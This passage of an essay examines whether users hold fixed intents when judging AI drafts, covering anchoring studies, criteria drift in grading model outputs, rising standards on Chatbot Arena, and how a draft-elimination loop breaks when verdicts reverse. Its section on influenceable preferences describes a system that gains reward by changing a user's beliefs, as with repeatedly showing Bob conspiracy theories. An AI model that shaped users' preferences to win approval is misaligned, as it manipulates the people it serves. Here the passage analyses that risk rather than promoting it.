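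The source of the starting number seems to matter most. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a ten-sided die to set a starting price for a bottle of wine. People with high rolls then asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. Ioannidis and colleagues also combined 19 studies and found no effect where people could see that the number was random, though few of the studies were of this kind. The effect was sizeable where the number was informative or might have seemed so, and stronger for unfamiliar goods. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which analyses 2,601 results on many kinds of judgment, likewise reports a large effect overall but a smaller one, or none, for random numbers.

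Someone who has never given a wedding speech may take a producer's first draft as a sign of what such speeches are like, so the draft could well influence them more than an obviously random number, such as a die roll, would. They may not even have a view of their own. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

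### Standards that move while people judge

Something similar happens when people grade the outputs of language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for writing automatic checks. They marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks. In the test task, a model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

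The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants, for instance, first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades.

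A participant who adds a criterion seems to be discovering an intent, but one who relaxes a criterion after seeing what the model usually produces is closer to letting the producer change that intent. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. A producer would treat those rejections as evidence of a stable standard that the participant no longer held.

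The study was small and short, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the specific outputs they saw. Later tools have built on the finding. The one in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) is designed on the assumption that people discover their scoring criteria by working with outputs, so users don't have to list them all in advance.

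Judgments also vary over longer periods. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 scientists rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers included one idea both times without telling them. Its two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so much of the variation may be noise rather than a shared drift. The scientists hardly changed how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

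Zhang and colleagues also used the first ratings to tune the system that picked ideas for the second round. Its picks agreed better with the first ratings, but the apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for the change in scientists' ratings of the repeated idea.

There is much stronger evidence that users become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can pick one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. A vote that both are bad rejects both outputs without giving a reason. The study analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024.

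For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair again. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed level. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, although the researchers had only labels describing the prompts, not their text. Voters may have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws, but it's impossible to tell which from the votes.

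Both studies suggest that how people rank options is more stable than the point at which they say "yes". A loop that asks users to compare drafts might therefore settle even if their acceptance of single drafts keeps shifting. The experiments with bets are a reason for caution, because in them even the ranking depended on the question.

### When a rejected output becomes acceptable

The elimination procedure fails if the user reverses even one judgment. If the user rejects an output x and later accepts it, no candidate h remains, because h would need both h(x) = 0 and h(x) = 1.

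Suppose the user removing duplicates from [1,2,3,2,4] rejects [1,2,3,4], which rules out the program that keeps the first copy of each number. The producer then shows [1,3,4]. The user realises that this drops both 2s, and goes back and accepts [1,2,3,4]. That acceptance rules out the other three programs. None of the four is left, although the user judged sincerely each time and now wants one of them.

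A user can reverse a verdict without changing their mind. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points. Suppose a user's ratings of a draft vary around 6 by that much, following a bell curve, and the user accepts any draft they rate above 7. They will accept this draft about 26% of the time, and two verdicts on it will disagree about 39% of the time, even if their intent never changes.

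An empty set at least shows the producer that something is wrong. But if the user never judges the same output twice, a change can go unnoticed. In the earlier example of the three flats, w is the weight on price, A is cheap, B has a short commute, and C is in between.

Suppose w is 0.2 at first and the user prefers B to A, which shows that w is below 0.5. The user then loses their job, and w rises to 0.9. They now prefer C to B, which shows that w is above 0.4. Both answers were true when the user gave them, but together they leave only weights between 0.4 and 0.5. C is the best flat at every weight in that range, so the producer recommends it with a calculated regret of zero. But the user's weight was never in that range, and A is now worth 0.83 to them, compared with 0.6 for C.

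The producer could ignore old judgments, but it would lose information. In the slide deck example, a producer that counts only the last 50 rejections can never rule out more than 50 of the 1,024 combinations. Asking the user to judge an old draft again is a more direct way to detect a change. Chen and colleagues used a similar idea to correct for rising standards. They estimated the monthly change from votes on other unchanged models, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

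### Preferences that a producer can influence

A producer may also do better by changing the user than by satisfying them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. The usual approach scores every action with one reward function, R. The paper instead uses R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

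In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores them at +100. After three showings, his scores add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time of each action will therefore keep showing them. In a rejection loop, this would appear as one rejection followed by a series of acceptances.

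Always using Bob's first opinion protects him only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a believer, the system will try to keep him believing, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often has to do nothing.

One reply is that users may change their minds because they have become better informed. The user who went back to [1,2,3,4] had learned what they would lose by deleting the 2s, and it would be unreasonable to hold them to their first answer. If every change were like this, the producer could give priority to the latest judgments and move towards what the user would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

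The verdicts alone don't show which changes are like this. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. Bob might dislike exercise sessions at first and value them once he is fitter. One check is to state the facts before showing any drafts. If being told "this deletes every copy of a repeated number" would have changed the user's first verdict, information probably explains the change. If only repeated exposure changes the verdict, influence is more likely. Asking users whether they feel better informed is less reliable, because the anchoring studies suggest that people can mistake an arbitrary number for useful information.

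### Starting from different first drafts

Researchers could test for a fixed intent by starting the same user's loop from different first drafts and seeing whether the final results agree. One run might begin with a funny wedding speech and another with a solemn one. Since the user will remember the first run, the researchers could leave several weeks between runs and vary which draft comes first across users.

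The experiment would also need pairs of runs that start from the same draft, because people's judgments vary even then. The starting point matters only if different first drafts lead to clearly larger differences between the final speeches than identical first drafts do. Each user would compare their two final speeches without being reminded which came from which run.

| Final results | User's verdict | Likely explanation |
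|---|---|---|
| Much the same | Accepts both | The user had an intent to find, or the producer leads every run to its own favourite |
| Different | Accepts both and has no preference | The intent allows both |
| Different | Prefers one, whichever run came first | The other run stopped too early |
| Different | Prefers the one they reached first | The loop helped to form the intent |

Using producers with different priors would help to show whether the producer is responsible when the results agree.

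Ariely and colleagues ran a version of this test with prices. They divided 53 students into eight groups, which bid for the chance to earn money by listening to an unpleasant noise. Some groups first considered a price of 10¢ and others a price of $1. Over nine rounds, the bids within seven of the eight groups moved closer together, so someone watching one of those groups would have seen convergence. But the two sets of groups didn't move towards a common price. For a minute of noise, students who had started with 10¢ asked for an average of 67¢, and those who had started with $1 asked for $2.11. Few people have a settled view of what a minute of noise is worth, so the starting point may matter less to someone who already knows what kind of speech they want.
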